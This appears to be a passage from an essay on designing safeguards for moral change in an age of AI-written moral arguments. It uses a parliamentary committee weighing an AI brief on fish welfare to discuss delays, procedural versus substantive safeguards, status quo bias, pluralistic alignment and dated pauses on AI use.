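This removes much of the intrusion that Hanson describes, but creates two other problems. If ordinary life keeps changing, values will drift during the reflection for the usual reasons, including competition and fashion, and some of that drift will be practically irreversible. Someone must also stop every government and company from building superintelligence for what Ord thinks should ideally be thousands of years, and that ban would need a formal structure even if the debate does not.

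Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. The committee's six-month wait fits that description, as do scientists' moratoria on particular kinds of research. His warning about consensus still applies to these pauses. A slowdown that has a sunset clause, as Williams recommends, and can be renewed by a simple majority is much less likely to become permanent than one that lasts until nearly everyone agrees to end it.

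### When a delay pays

Suppose a society is about to adopt a moral change and considers waiting first. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses nine quantities:

- p is the chance that the change is an improvement;
- G is the yearly gain if it is an improvement;
- L is the yearly loss if it is a mistake;
- D is the length of the delay in years;
- d is the share of bad changes that the delay catches;
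- M is the number of years a bad change would last;
- f is the share of good changes that people wrongly reject because of the delay;
- H is the number of further years lost when they do;
- 1 − p is the chance that the change is a mistake.

Delay pays when

(1 − p) · d · L · M > p · G · (D + f · H).

The left side is the expected benefit of waiting. If the change is a mistake and the delay catches it, the society avoids M years of loss. The right side is the expected harm of waiting. If the change is good, the society goes without the gains from it for D years, and in some cases it rejects the change and goes without them for H more years.

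Let p be 0.7, G and L both 1, D two years, d 0.5, f 0.05 and H ten years. The loss from waiting is 0.7 × (2 + 0.5), or 1.75. The gain is 0.15 × M, where M is the number of years a mistake would last, so it is 1.5 for 10 years and 15 for 100. The two are equal when M is about 11.7 years. With these numbers, a two-year delay is slightly harmful if people would correct the mistake in a decade and very beneficial if it would last a century.

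The break-even point moves a good deal when one of the other numbers changes:

| What changes | Cost of waiting | How long a mistake must last for delay to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 | 11.7 years |
| The change is 90 per cent likely to be good (p = 0.9) | 2.25 | 45 years |
| The delay catches only a tenth of bad changes (d = 0.1) | 1.75 | 58 years |
| A wrongly rejected change stays rejected for 200 years (H = 200) | 8.4 | 56 years |
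| A mistake does ten times as much harm per year (L = 10) | 1.75 | 1.2 years |
| The delay lasts 10,000 years (D = 10,000) | 7,000 | 46,700 years |

Even so, M usually determines the answer, because it varies far more than the shares and chances, which can't go above 1. A mistake might last a few months or, if it concerned the settlement of other galaxies, billions of years. Supporters of the long reflection can accept a delay of 10,000 years because they expect some mistakes to last far longer than the 46,700 years in the last row.

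M also has a practical advantage. The committee members disagree about p, but they can discuss how hard the fish law would be to repeal without first agreeing about fish. They should estimate how long the effects of a bad law would last, which may be longer than it takes to repeal it. If fish farmers had sold their boats and left the coast, repealing the law might not bring the industry back.

Suppose a bad fish law would last five years, until a new parliament repealed it. On the original figures, a six-month wait loses 0.7. If the committee catches half of all bad changes in that time, waiting is worthwhile when a mistake would last more than 4.7 years, so the rule is just worth having. If it catches only a quarter, the break-even point is 9.3 years and the committee should vote now. The members' impatience is reasonable for a law like this. They would have much less reason to be impatient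 about releasing engineered fish into the sea, because no later vote could bring the fish back.

Rejection can be hard to reverse too, so anyone who defends delay by pointing to permanent mistakes has to consider that a good change might also be lost permanently. Suppose a bad change and a wrongful rejection would both last the same very long time. Delay is still better on the original figures, because it has a 0.15 chance of preventing a lasting mistake and only a 0.035 chance of causing a lasting loss. If waiting made people reason so badly that they caught only a tenth of bad changes and rejected a tenth of good ones, those chances would be 0.03 and 0.07, and delay would not be worthwhile however long the effects lasted.

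Larks's argument therefore matters most for the longest delays, where the stakes on both sides could be permanent and the growth and competition that keep people reasoning well are most likely to be missing. For a short delay with a date for a second vote, H is small and people's habits of reasoning have little time to decay. Gloor's comment raises a problem that better estimates would not solve. To count a change as caught or wrongly rejected, someone must already have a standard for good changes, and a long enough delay could alter that standard.

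The calculation also assumes that an undetected mistake does the same total harm whether it starts now or later, and that people learn nothing from a change after adopting it. If early experience with the law would reveal its faults, adopting it now and reviewing it soon could catch more mistakes than waiting.

### Who pays while others wait

The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Stocker objects to how the long reflection would distribute them. It might be wonderful for philosophers with time to read, but many other people would have to give up things they wanted, such as new technologies, for descendants more distant from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. A reflection lasting 10,000 years would impose this on about 500 generations. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who protested against treating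 living people as pillars for a floor on which others would someday dance.

People in that position would have good reason to break the agreement. They might gain more by settling the galaxy first than by waiting for a wiser plan, and everyone would know that others were tempted to do the same. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep people to the agreement. Whether to set up such institutions would be another large choice that people would have to make before the reflection began.

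He thinks the best reply is that the reflection could be quick. A computer the size of a planet could in principle repeat all the thinking humans have ever done in a fraction of a second, so if the answers only need computation, a few days might be enough, which would spare the 500 generations. But people would still have to build the computer safely, and they could make irreversible mistakes while doing so. Stocker also doubts that there is one best way for people to live, in which case no amount of computing would find it.

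In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what people alive today would lose by waiting for superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and about 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live on average if they always faced the death rate of a healthy young adult. In this model, launching at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching, provided the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

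When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. A short wait is enough if research goes very fast, while a longer wait mostly means more deaths from ordinary causes if research hardly advances.

Bostrom's result depends on counting only people who already exist. He notes his own earlier finding that very long delays could be best if future generations also count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an overall judgement would need to include other important factors. His model also concerns when to launch a technology and doesn't directly cover when to act on a moral argument.

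Still, the same delay harms some people much more than others. A healthy twenty-year-old can wait ten years for a cure, while someone old or gravely ill may not live to receive it. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off further shortens the best delay.

In moral reform, the people who choose to wait are often not the ones harmed by the delay. Legislators who put off laws against slavery lost little, while enslaved people lost years of freedom. The committee members lose nothing during the six months, and the fish slaughtered in that time gain nothing from a law passed afterwards. Fish cannot vote on the rule or break it, so the instability that Stocker predicts for the long reflection would not end this delay early. The committee can reduce the harm to fish by refusing licences for new farms until it has voted, since it could still grant them later if the bill failed.

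## The reply that safeguards protect procedure, not conclusions

A defender of the committee's rules can admit that waiting harms fish and still deny that the rules protect the belief that fish don't matter. The rules govern how members consider an AI's moral argument, but members can still accept it.

This reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of safeguard. A procedural safeguard governs how people argue for moral views and adopt them, whichever view wins. A substantive safeguard makes a particular moral conclusion harder to change than its rivals. If parliament ordered its AI systems never to question which animals the law covers, the order would be substantive, because it would protect only the current list. A rule that every brief must give its sources would be procedural, because it would apply equally to briefs for and against protecting fish.

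If present morality contains grave errors, a substantive safeguard will probably protect some of them. A procedural safeguard leaves them open to challenge, because it requires both people who want a moral change and people who resist it to give reasons that others can examine and dispute. It doesn't guarantee that the best view will win, or that it will win in time to help anyone.

### An open contest of opinion

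The reply has an early source in *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as proof. He points out that entire generations have been sure of things that later generations found absurd. He adds that much of what people believe depends on where they were born, and that the causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

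Mill considers an objection that supporters of restrictions on AI could also raise. Governments levy taxes and fight wars even though they might be wrong, so they might also be entitled to suppress ideas they judge harmful. He answers that people may act on a belief when everyone has had the chance to refute it, but may not assume it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. The beliefs we have most reason to hold, he writes, have "no safeguard to rest on, but a standing invitation to the whole world" to disprove them.

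On Mill's reasoning, Parliament may act on a belief by applying the current animal-protection law for another six months, but it would be wrong to protect that belief from refutation by keeping the AI's brief from the members.

This holds even if AI systems have no right to speak. Mill argues that the special harm of silencing an opinion falls on everyone who doesn't hear it. They lose the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, and the clearer understanding that comes from answering it if it is false. He also denies that a government may protect a doubtful belief because society depends on it, since people can dispute a belief's usefulness as much as its truth. A government that stopped AI systems from questioning the special status of human beings because it thought doubt would weaken social trust would still have to let them dispute whether doubt has that effect.

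But Mill assumes that discussion and experience gradually correct people's mistakes. If AI produces the persuasive but wrong arguments that Dai fears, more discussion might spread errors as easily as it removes them. So Mill's case supports letting members read the brief, but it offers less guidance on how soon they should act on it.

### Judges as referees

The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely applied a similar idea to courts in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and developed the argument further in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). American judges can strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution, but some of its clauses are so vague that judges must decide what to read into them. If judges read in the values they think fundamental, unelected people overrule elected ones on moral questions.

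Ely wanted judges to protect the process by which a society chooses its values. In his view they should intervene in two situations:

- the people in power are blocking the channels of political change, such as voting and free speech, so that they can stay in power;
- a majority keeps favouring itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need.

He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in because one team has gained an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored. He thought judges suited this job because they don't have to win elections, whereas politicians have an interest in keeping the channels blocked. Safeguards for collective reflection raise the same concern. If the committee's chair decided which documents counted as moral arguments written by AI and disliked the fish bill, the chair could use the waiting rule to stall it, so an outsider should decide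 that instead.

Ely argues from history that Americans have rarely written particular values into their Constitution, and that the attempts have mostly failed. The original document protected slavery, and removing that protection took a civil war. An amendment of 1919 banned alcohol, and another repealed the ban fourteen years later. Yet of the eleven amendments adopted from 1913 until Ely wrote, five widened the right to vote.

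This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ely discounts most of the surviving values as obscure, uncontroversial or mixed up with procedure, so almost no lasting value could count against him. He also admits a large exception, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery because slavery was morally intolerable. He thinks treating it as mainly a rule about procedure would distort it. The amendment has lasted, which shows that a substantive safeguard can protect a moral gain as well as an error, though people who think they are protecting a gain may be wrong.

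Ely's second ground for intervention suggests that a procedural safeguard can also help a new moral view. When officials give a benefit to some people, usually people like themselves, he would have courts require them to extend it to others or explain convincingly why not. The AI's argument about hens has the same form, since parliament must either protect salmon too or identify a relevant difference. A rule that made parliament answer such arguments in public would make unwelcome ones harder to ignore while leaving the outcome open.

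### Steering without a fixed destination

Mill and Ely were defending institutions that already existed in some form. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill asks what a society should aim for when it expects superintelligence and doesn't know what the best future would be. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, without having settled in advance what that would be. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can know to climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

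MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias look appalling now, and he expects ours to look the same to our descendants. The other approach, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that isn't enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people need some way to decide which comes first. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

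His provisional list of what a viatopia might contain includes things useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for choosing well: keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public deliberation so better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but a society could meet these conditions without stopping to debate for centuries.

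Viatopia therefore gives a reason beyond fairness to protect procedure. People who don't yet know where they should be going need to be able to change direction. The essay does not show that any existing procedure lets better arguments win, and it leaves the concrete design to later essays.

### Three questions to ask about a rule

None of these writers offers a test for telling a procedural safeguard from a substantive one. The following three questions are an original formulation that draws on their arguments:

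1. Could a view that nobody holds today enter the debate and win?
2. Does the rule treat arguments for and against the status quo alike?
3. Can the people whom the rule binds end it?

A rule can fail on the first question without mentioning any moral view. If the committee heard claims only from affected parties in person, the wording would be neutral, but nobody could present the case for fish. Judging a rule therefore requires looking at how it works in practice as well as at its wording.

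The second question is a test for rules that burden one side more than the other. Suppose the committee required independent confirmation of every AI argument for changing the law but accepted AI arguments for keeping it unchecked. An error in the existing law could then survive because nobody had checked the arguments for keeping that law.

Mill argued that certainty does not justify closing a debate. The third question follows from this point, because the people who write a safeguard can also be wrong about it.

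A rule can pass all three questions and still be bad. If the committee settled moral questions by tossing a coin, a new view could win, both sides would have equal chances, and members could vote to stop using the coin. But moral change would then depend on luck rather than reasons. The three questions help detect a bias towards present views, but people need other evidence to judge whether a procedure improves their reasoning.

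### Whether any procedure is neutral

Laurence Tribe, another American constitutional lawyer, criticized Ely's approach in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). Tribe pointed out that the Constitution openly protects some substantive values, including religious freedom and private property. He also argued that its procedures make sense only in light of such values. A society gives an accused person a hearing partly because it thinks people deserve a certain respect, and it can't decide who may vote without a view about who should have a say.

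His strongest argument is that a judge who looks only at the process can't explain why a law against theft is acceptable but a law against the Mass is not. Each law burdens a minority, pickpockets or Catholics, that might lose every vote. To tell the two laws apart, the judge needs a view about which activities people have a right to pursue.

Ely had already answered part of this. He accepted that participation is itself a value, but distinguished protecting how people make decisions from putting a particular good beyond the reach of those decisions. Tribe's first point doesn't undermine that distinction. When a committee requires a hearing for both sides, it commits itself to the value of hearing them, but it doesn't decide anything about fish.

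Ely's answer works less well when people disagree about who belongs in the process. For courts to protect neglected minorities, as Ely proposes, someone must decide whether a majority can wrong fish, which is the question before the committee. A procedure that ignores the interests of fish favours the present law, but giving fish voting representatives would mean assuming that the bill's supporters are right.

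A partial solution is to require the committee to appoint an advocate for fish, which it could do without assuming that fish have moral standing. Mill notes that the Catholic Church heard a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint, and it conceded nothing to the devil by doing so. Only people would vote, so the procedure would still not be fully neutral, but members would have to hear the case they were most likely to overlook.

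Doerfler and Moyn (2022) continue Tribe's line of criticism, arguing that Ely was wrong about both of the jobs he gave to courts, protecting minorities and keeping the channels of change open. They cite the empirical record and claim that nobody can separate democracy from ideology. McLoughlin's *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law* (2009) finds that courts have not applied Ely's theory in most areas, but that clearing the channels of change has become an organising principle of American election law. The principle may suit elections better because they have a known aim and votes that officials can count. Moral argument has neither, so a referee has more room to bring in his own opinions.

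MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* recommends values that are open-minded, ecumenical and morally exploratory. The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, raises a related objection, that these values are not neutral towards people who reject them. He argues that taking deep moral disagreement seriously means tolerating people who are closed-minded or wary of moral risk. He also asks who authorised MacAskill and his movement to legislate for humanity, and predicts resentment and political resistance from people who feel overlooked.

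Defenders of procedural safeguards should concede some of this, because their rules do favour people who are willing to give reasons and listen to other people's. A member of parliament who regards a religious commandment as final can still state it, persuade others and win the vote on fish, but she can't have a rule that stops others from disputing the commandment, and she may feel that as a loss. Schliesser's question about authority is easier to answer for a parliament, which voters have elected and can replace, than for a company that decides by itself how exploratory its AI should be about ethics.

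### Who benefits while people wait

The committee's six-month wait applies to every moral argument written by AI, whichever side it supports, but nearly all the burden of delay falls on the side that wants to protect fish. The farms operate under the present law throughout the wait. If the AI had written a brilliant case against protecting fish, its supporters would have lost nothing by waiting, because they already had the law they wanted.

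All lawmaking has this feature to some extent. A bill changes nothing until parliament passes it, and a parliament that adopted every proposal on the day it arrived would favour whichever proposal came last. A waiting period can therefore be procedural and still affect outcomes. The important questions are how much extra advantage it gives the existing arrangement and whether parliament does anything to offset that advantage.

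Interim protection for fish, such as the freeze on new licences, is one way to do so. Parliament could also make the vote automatic on the last day of the wait, so that opponents couldn't prolong the wait by doing nothing. Members might then choose between two texts, one bringing fish under the law and the other giving reasons for leaving them out. Neither would take effect by default, so supporters of the present law would need a majority for their reasons, just as supporters of change need one to extend the law.

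Such a vote would still not remove the psychological advantage of the familiar option. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among the same six combinations of price and reliability, and marked each group's existing service as the status quo. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 per cent chose their existing service, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent chose their existing service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable, more expensive one.

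Some of those customers may have had good reasons, such as having already adapted their homes to the supply. Bostrom and Ord admit that single studies of this kind often have other explanations, but they say further experiments have ruled out many of them. If members of parliament are like those customers, many would favour the current fish law partly because it is current, and would have favoured a stricter one if they had inherited it.

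### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse, one asks whether lowering it would make things better. If they say no, they must explain why the present level happens to be better than those on either side. If they can't, they have reason to suspect the bias.

Their own example is human intelligence. Many people think that raising it safely would have bad results overall, but few of them would want to lower it. Those who hold both views must believe that intelligence is now at about the right level. But at most levels, a small change in one direction would improve the results. Without a special reason, it would be a surprising coincidence if the current level were one of the few exceptions.

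The same test applies to AI help with moral questions. Suppose the committee now receives one AI brief on each bill, and a member thinks more would make its decisions worse. Her colleagues can ask whether the committee should receive none. If she says no, because the argument about hens was valuable, she should explain why one brief is best. The present amount of AI help resulted from what companies had managed to build and what parliament's staff were willing to buy, and nobody chose it by working out how much help makes moral judgement most reliable.

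She might answer that more AI help risks large losses for small gains, especially if Dai is right about persuasion. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments from risk but insist that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because results can also turn out better than expected. She would need to show that the expected losses exceed the expected gains. She should also count the dangers that more AI help might reduce, such as an error in the first brief that a second system would have caught.

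Another possible answer is that change is disruptive. Members may need time to learn how to check an AI's reasoning, and a sudden increase in AI advice could overwhelm them. That would justify a pause while they learn. But the disruption would end while the benefits of better advice could continue, so this answer would support a limit with an exit condition more than a permanent one.

Bostrom and Ord allow that a quantity may be near its best level if evolution has adjusted it over a long time and the surroundings haven't changed. She could also argue by analogy that people have gradually adjusted parliamentary debate over centuries to work well. But people wrote all the arguments during that time, so the analogy would support returning to debate without AI and gives no reason to keep the present amount of AI use.

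A member who wants less AI help than parliament has today gives a consistent answer. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. His view may pass the test. Someone who wants courts to remove the AI tools that juries already use could also pass it. That person might still be wrong, but not because of a preference for the status quo.

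The test also applies to critics of safeguards. If they think a six-month wait makes decisions worse, one can ask whether parliament should also spend less time on moral arguments written by people. If they say no, they must explain why the ordinary timetable is right for both kinds of argument.

Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to answer people who object to the risks or costs of change. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe, permanent treatment that makes up for the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody interferes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for the treatment even if the water had never contained poison.

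A flood of misleading propaganda might worsen the committee's moral judgement, and an AI adviser might restore it by exposing bad arguments. If the propaganda then stopped, members who kept the adviser would judge better than they did before it began. If it would be foolish to dismiss the adviser at that point, they had good reason to use one from the start. But the comparison depends on the adviser improving their judgement, just as Bostrom and Ord's argument depends on the assumption that the treatment is medically safe. People in the dispute over safeguards disagree about whether an adviser would do so. One that only made members more confident would seem to pass the double reversal test as easily as one that made them wiser.

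The test is also weaker for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak. Someone can sensibly think that the best amount of AI involvement lies between none and a complete handoff, so the test is a stronger challenge to opponents of a second brief than to opponents of handoff. AI help also comes in different kinds, and a fact-checking system may improve a debate that a speechwriting system would spoil. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

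### Procedures that are hard to change

The last item on MacAskill's list creates a problem for the reply. Forethought's essay suggests that a viatopia needs enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". A society that made its way of deciding hard to change could lock in a faulty procedure, which might keep producing the same wrong moral conclusions even though the society had not locked in the conclusions themselves.

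Some stability is necessary, because otherwise the first group to win a debate could prevent further debate. Ely had this danger in mind when he warned about people in power who block the channels of change. A procedure should therefore be hard for a temporary majority to destroy. MacAskill's wording allows for this, since a society can still overturn something that is hard to overturn. A rule that two successive parliaments could repeal by a two-thirds vote would be stable but still reversible. If repeal required everyone's consent, it would be possible only in theory, and Hanson's warning about consensus would apply.

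The American amendments that widened the vote show that people can use a demanding procedure to improve the procedure itself, but those it excludes may have to wait for others to act. The Constitution bound women, but most could not vote for the politicians who decided whether women should have the vote, so they had to persuade men to change it. A safeguard can likewise be legally repealable even though some of the people who live under it have no say in its repeal, so the third question should include whether everyone bound by a rule has a say in ending it.

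How a rule should end also depends on what it does. A rule that restricts moral argument, or delays action on it, should lapse unless people renew it, as Williams recommends for policies in general. A rule that keeps debate open should stay in force until people repeal it, because a government that feared criticism could otherwise let it expire. Some rules do both. The requirement for a second AI brief gives members another argument, but it also stops them from voting until the brief arrives. Parliament could keep the requirement to hear both sides and put a time limit on the power to delay a vote.

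## Which forms of each safeguard block change

Pluralism requirements, slowdowns and AI-free zones can each keep new moral views out or let them in, depending on how they are designed. The three questions about procedural safeguards help to tell these versions apart: could a new view win, does the rule treat both sides alike, and can the people it binds end it?

### Mirroring opinion or admitting reasons

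If parliament required AI systems to represent moral views fairly, the rule could mean that their answers must mirror public opinion, so that a position with 60 per cent support appears in 60 per cent of answers. It could also mean that they must present any view supported by reasons that others can examine, however few people hold it.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism in AI models:

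- An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

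*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with a city that might add car-free streets. Half the residents want many more, 30 per cent want more with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change. An Overton model would describe all three positions. A steerable model would prioritise access for people with limited mobility if a user asked it to. A distributional model would give the three positions in shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

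The mirror rule requires distributional pluralism. A rule that admits any reasoned view is closer to Overton pluralism, but Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. They also suggest that developers could require a minimum level of support. An unpopular view with a good case can qualify on the evidence, but a support threshold would exclude it.

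Suppose 2 per cent of the public thinks fish should have the same legal protection as hens, and 100 people each ask an AI system what the law on fish farms should be.

| Rule for the AI's answers | Answers in 100 that contain the reform view | If nobody held the view yet |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the most popular view | 0 | 0 |
| Give one view at a time, in proportion to its support | 2 on average | 0 |
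| Give every view with at least 5 per cent support | 0 | 0 |
| Give the view from the perspective the user names | As many as ask for it | As many as describe it |
| Give every reasoned view that anyone has put forward | 100 | 100, once a person or an AI has stated it |

Under the mirror rule, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 answers contains the reform view, and someone who asks ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. The rule fails the first question, because a view with no supporters never appears. It also fails the second. If everyone else backs the present law, the case for that law appears 49 times as often as the case against it, only because the law has more supporters.

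An AI that mirrors survey results still allows opinion to change. If campaigners raise support for a reform to 20 per cent by other means, the AI's answers will reflect that once someone repeats the survey. It also gives the reform view more exposure than an AI that always repeats the majority's opinion. But it becomes a serious obstacle when people get most of their moral arguments from AI, because campaigners then have few other ways to persuade them.

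Suppose two people in 100 want a reform, and an AI system matches public opinion by favoring the reform in two of every 100 answers. Those two answers may not reach anyone who could learn from them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) distinguishes the spread of a system's answers across all users from the answers one user gets after stating an opinion. A system that tends to agree with its users could give both answers to the two people who already want the reform, and so match public opinion exactly without showing anyone a new idea.

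Someone must also decide whose opinion to mirror, since a view with 2 per cent support nationally might have 30 per cent among marine biologists. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether the reference should be global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups, and warns that copying present opinion may reproduce the inequalities that shaped it. A model that matches the national total can still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group choose an option, and a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50 per cent right.

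Researchers have worked much more on models that mirror the distribution of people's views (distributional pluralism) than on models that present an open list of reasoned views (Overton pluralism). *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), for example, uses detailed data on people's values to bring a model's answers closer to the human distribution. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim, counting some more than once, and assigned 18 to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable pluralism and only 4 to Overton pluralism. They don't claim that their selection represents the whole field. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another model to summarise their output.

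Wu and Bodhwani want Overton models to cover views that people support or have judged defensible, since a model can produce many different answers that represent nobody. This is a sensible way to check whether an AI describes existing disagreement accurately. But a new argument from an AI starts with no supporters, so a parliament would need a separate way to consider it.

Limits that developers themselves set can also keep views out. *POW* (2025), an audit of models' political answers, found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, left or right, or for economically right-wing, socially liberal ones. Requiring neutral answers wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

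### The dilemma of encoding a moral consensus

Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that engineers impede moral progress if they build the present moral consensus into machines, but that people are likely to reject machines with more progressive values.

The first half of the argument starts with companies' incentive to build their users' values into machines, since people trust machines whose moral judgements match their own. Engineers can't avoid this by encoding only widely accepted principles such as human rights, because those principles don't settle whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. People then come to rely on the machine and lose some of their ability and motivation to question it. Moral minorities have won over majorities through argument, example and self-sacrifice, but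 these have less influence on decisions that people have handed to a machine.

Kenward and Sinclair compare this with law, where old rules can outlive their purpose because later rules build on them and people find reasons to defend what exists. English employment law, for instance, still contains rules from the time of "master and servant". They also think a machine's approval could ease the discomfort of people who profess better values than they practise. Someone who says animals matter but buys the cheapest salmon might ask an AI modelled on ordinary shoppers, hear that her choice is fine, and stop worrying.

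Kenward and Sinclair count a change in values as progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without increasing human rights violations. Many sets of values would pass that test, so an engineer who encodes one of them imposes a personal choice on everyone else, whereas one who copies prevailing norms can at least claim some democratic backing.

People often belittle anyone who seems to claim moral superiority, especially when they don't want to follow that person's advice. They also discount the opinions of outsiders, and an argument from a distrusted group can strengthen the opposite view. A machine is an extreme outsider. It also can't inspire anyone through personal sacrifice, so it has to rely on giving reasons, which Kenward and Sinclair consider one of the least effective ways to change people's values.

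People may accept an AI's advice when it confirms their views and dismiss it when it challenges them. If so, even advice that challenged and confirmed current moral views equally often would favour those views overall.

The evidence is indirect, however. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote. They knew of no research on whether people belittle moral advice from machines as they do advice from human do-gooders, and they accept that progressive machines might sometimes help. Their article also came out before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that answers a person's objections may persuade better than a machine that only gives a verdict.

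Their dilemma also applies mainly to machines that favour one set of values. An AI that presents every reasoned view gives people no single verdict to rely on and doesn't claim to be more virtuous than they are. It therefore avoids much of the dilemma, although users can still ask it which view is right.

### Who decides what counts as reasoned

A rule that admits every reasoned view needs someone to apply it, and that person may find unfamiliar arguments unreasonable. The parliamentary clerk could reduce this risk by checking only the form of a submission, which would have to include a claim, a reason for it and a description of what evidence would count against it. Since an AI could write a thousand such submissions overnight, the clerk would also need to group those that made the same argument.

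Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can create false balance, in which a weak view seems as well founded as a strong one. They suggest showing the support for each answer or its degree of certainty. The committee's brief could report that 2 per cent of the public holds the reform view and separately describe how good the evidence on pain in fish is. Members would still learn what the mirror would have shown about public opinion, but they would also see the reform argument despite its unpopularity.

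Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want firmer limits. They argue that even sincere and widely shared human values often damage societies, so AI should not simply reflect them. They want developers to train AI to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow pluralism only inside those limits. They prefer these limits, which they call substantive, to a procedural remedy. Yet the accuracy requirement applies equally to both sides of a moral dispute, since a false claim about pain in fish violates it whichever side makes it.

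The lawfulness limit is meant to stop an AI from helping people take bribes, fabricate evidence or evade the courts. It doesn't imply that every law is just. If a developer also stopped its system from arguing that a law should change, the limit would protect existing morality and fail the first question.

### A ban without a date and a pause with one

An open-ended ban and a dated pause have the same effect at first, but the ban lasts until someone lifts it, while the pause ends on a set date unless someone extends it.

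*Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (Friedler and Turner Lee, 2025) calls for a ban on students' use of AI for essays, homework and most other schoolwork until people know how it affects learning and have put sufficient safeguards in place. Meeting these conditions would end the ban, but there is no date for doing so and no one is named to decide when they have been met. A ban can also make the conditions harder to meet, because researchers can't observe the effects of AI on students who don't use it and would have to rely on schools elsewhere.

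A parliamentary ban on AI moral advice "until it is reliable" would be worse, because without an agreed way to score moral advice, opponents could always say that it had not yet proved reliable. Parliament could repeal the ban, which would formally satisfy the third question. In practice, supporters would first have to prove that the advice was reliable, and nobody knows how to do that.

In September 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for public school students through eighth grade, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). The city plans to spend the year studying how AI affects students before deciding what to do next, as Digital Trends' *Schools are embracing AI* (2026) reports. The pause therefore has a purpose as well as an end date, but the city will judge the results of its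 own ban. Los Angeles has blocked generative AI on school devices for students in all grades while officials write a policy. Hindustan Times' *Another big AI ban hits US schools* reports that the block covers the 2026–27 school year.

The fish committee could write its own pause more precisely:

- The pause ends after six months, whether or not anyone has finished reviewing it.
- The national audit office, which has no stake in the fish bill, is the reviewer.
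- The office gives members practice briefs that contain deliberate errors, half of them written by AI and half by people.
- The pause ends early if members catch as large a share of the errors in the AI briefs as in the human ones.

The practice briefs would test how well members can check an AI's work, without requiring anyone to know the right answer about fish. Members who disagree about the bill could therefore accept the same test result.

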